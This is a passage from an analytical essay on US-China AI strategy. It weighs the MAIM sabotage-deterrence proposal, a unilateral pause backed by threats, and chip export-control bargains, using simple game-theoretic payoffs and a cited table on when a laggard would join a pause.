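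Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also objected that a country that gives up its AI programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, China gets 12 by racing while the US holds back, and 10 if both hold back. If a disabled project left China with the same 10, racing would never be worth less than holding back, however likely the sabotage was to succeed, so the threat could not deter it. If it left China with 5, because of the wasted money and the damage, the sabotage would need more than about a 29% chance of success to deter China. If it left China with nothing, about 17% would be enough. The threat therefore works only if trying and failing leaves China considerably worse off than never trying.

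Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a rival that ignored it. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but they concede that a determined rival would continue.

### Vulnerability or protection?

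Mazarr worries most that the threat would itself cause a war. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, and he argues that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes official policy. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence creates this danger regardless of policy, and that agreed warnings and steps would make it more manageable. Their argument is strongest if governments already expect a sudden, decisive American or Chinese advantage, but if governments don't expect one, announcing the policy could lead them to.

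AI accidents would make governments more likely to misread each other. A text published by Tsinghua CISS warns that the great powers could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A government that expected sabotage would be quicker to make that mistake.

Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, conceal and protect its own. Both would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient, as part of a strategy that does not aim to limit the pace of AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment worth starting a war over, though the acceleration during 2026 makes this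 less safe to assume.

The two policies conflict on security, because the US can't make its AI companies theft-proof and also leave them exposed enough to reassure China. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want American data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that China could see what was happening inside. Someone who wants to protect the American lead needs the best available security, because China could otherwise steal the models.

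### Stopping first, then threatening

Some supporters of a pause want the US to stop its own work on superintelligence, publicly promise not to resume it, and threaten to escalate with conventional weapons if China refuses to stop too. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related policy in *Time* in 2023, but as part of an international agreement whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

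A US threat to disable China's AI project is more likely to deter China if the US has already stopped its own. Under these payoffs, while the US is racing, China gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China also gets 0 when its project is disabled, the threat can't deter it unless it is certain to succeed, because China would do no better by holding back. Once the US has stopped, China gets 10 by stopping too, so it has something to lose by racing. The US would also be asking China to do only what it has already done itself, so its threat would look less like a bid for dominance and other countries would have less reason to oppose it.

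A US that had stopped racing would also have a more believable motive for fighting. It could no longer respond to a dangerous Chinese project by trying to finish its own sooner, so it would be more frightened of the project and might really be willing to fight. Delaney similarly argues that a Chinese government worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects, and that attacking while racing ahead would probably lead the US to escalate.

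But restarting American training would be much less dangerous than bombing China, so Beijing would expect Washington to try that first. The threat of force would become more believable as the pause continued and the US became less able to restart, but by then China might have caught up.

The threat would also still be directed at a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. If Beijing agreed, it might defy the threat, and a president who had staked American credibility on it would have to back down or attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or deny them to rivals. A strike meant to enforce a pause would look the same to Beijing as one meant to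 secure American dominance, especially if the US had kept its data centres and research teams so that it could restart.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose the threat lowered the probability of losing control by 4 percentage points and raised the probability of nuclear war by 2. Considering only those two effects, the threat would be worthwhile if losing control were more than half as bad as the war. If it instead lowered the probability of losing control by 1 point and raised the probability of war by 5, losing control would have to be more than five times as bad as the war. Someone who expects an AI outside human control to kill everyone might accept even the second trade-off, but few governments would.

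### Offering relief from controls

A bargain would give Beijing a reason to accept limits without threatening it. The US has something to trade because Chinese companies badly want American chips. But an export control meant to deny China technology has to stay in place whatever China does, so the US can't also offer to lift it in return for compliance. Washington could divide the controls, for instance by keeping its limits on chipmaking machines permanently and offering access to chips in exchange for restraint.

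Renting chips to China would be safer for the US than selling them. China could abandon a limit on training overnight, and any chips it had bought would keep working for years, whereas the owners of rented chips could cut off access. The US could let Chinese companies rent chips only in data centres open to inspectors from both countries, so that China would have to accept verification to get access. The Chinese government would dislike relying on a service that the US could switch off, and might prefer to wait for Huawei to make better chips.

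A harder problem is that the two countries want different outcomes. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan in *AI 2040* as a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually, perhaps over a decade. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, but that Washington would probably refuse these terms. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If the US insisted on staying at least six months ahead and China refused to be more than three months behind, good inspections would not help them agree.

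Other concessions might close such a gap. China could accept a longer American lead in exchange for chips to run existing models, a share of medical discoveries or tariff relief. A poor offer also makes a threat harder to use. If China valued mutual restraint at only 4, because it would freeze the American lead, a threat to disable its project would work only if the US had a better than 67% chance of doing so, instead of 17%, even if losing the project left China with nothing.

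### Seeking a wider lead and China's help

Under Amodei's plan, Washington would slow American AI development, tighten controls on China and eventually seek Chinese cooperation. Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. He thinks this emphasis is wrong because chip controls do not make China more afraid of catastrophe.

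The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show how far pressure and reassurance have opposite effects. The table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the laggard to join a leader's pause, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, with uncertainty set at 0.1. Lower numbers mean the laggard is easier to persuade.

| Leader's chance of winning | Winner takes everything (*W* = 1) | *W* = 0.7 | *W* = 0.5 |
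|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In this model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.84 would cancel the effect of controls that raised the American chance of winning from 80% to 95%, and reducing it to 0.5 would far outweigh it. The winner's advantage depends partly on how hostile the countries are and how much the loser still benefits from the winner's AI. The US could therefore tighten controls and still make a pause more attractive to China if it also convinced Beijing that coming second would be tolerable.

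The US would find it difficult to reassure China. Delaney doubts that any promise the US made before it had superintelligence could bind it afterwards. He considers whether the US could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build AI without that safeguard, but he thinks Washington might be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. Trump's talk of dominating the future makes reassurance harder.

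The model also assumes that controls only widen the gap. It leaves out the possibility that the US could offer to lift them, which would give China more to gain by pausing. Sinha's objection is therefore strong against permanent controls but weaker against controls that the US has credibly offered to lift in return for a pause.

Pressure does not automatically end talks. During the chip disputes of 2026, Trump announced joint guardrails with China only four days after the new US rule on overseas computing. But the controls have had drawbacks. Qing Yuan partly blamed them in an essay for stalled work on AI risk, and Chinese commentators took Amodei's request for tighter controls as evidence that his concern about safety was a pretext.

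None of this tests whether China would limit its AI development in return for looser export controls, because the US is not known to have offered such a deal. When the US allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, none of the known conditions limited how China develops AI. The US has relaxed some controls and tightened others, but China has no evidence yet that slowing its own AI development would lead the US to ease them.
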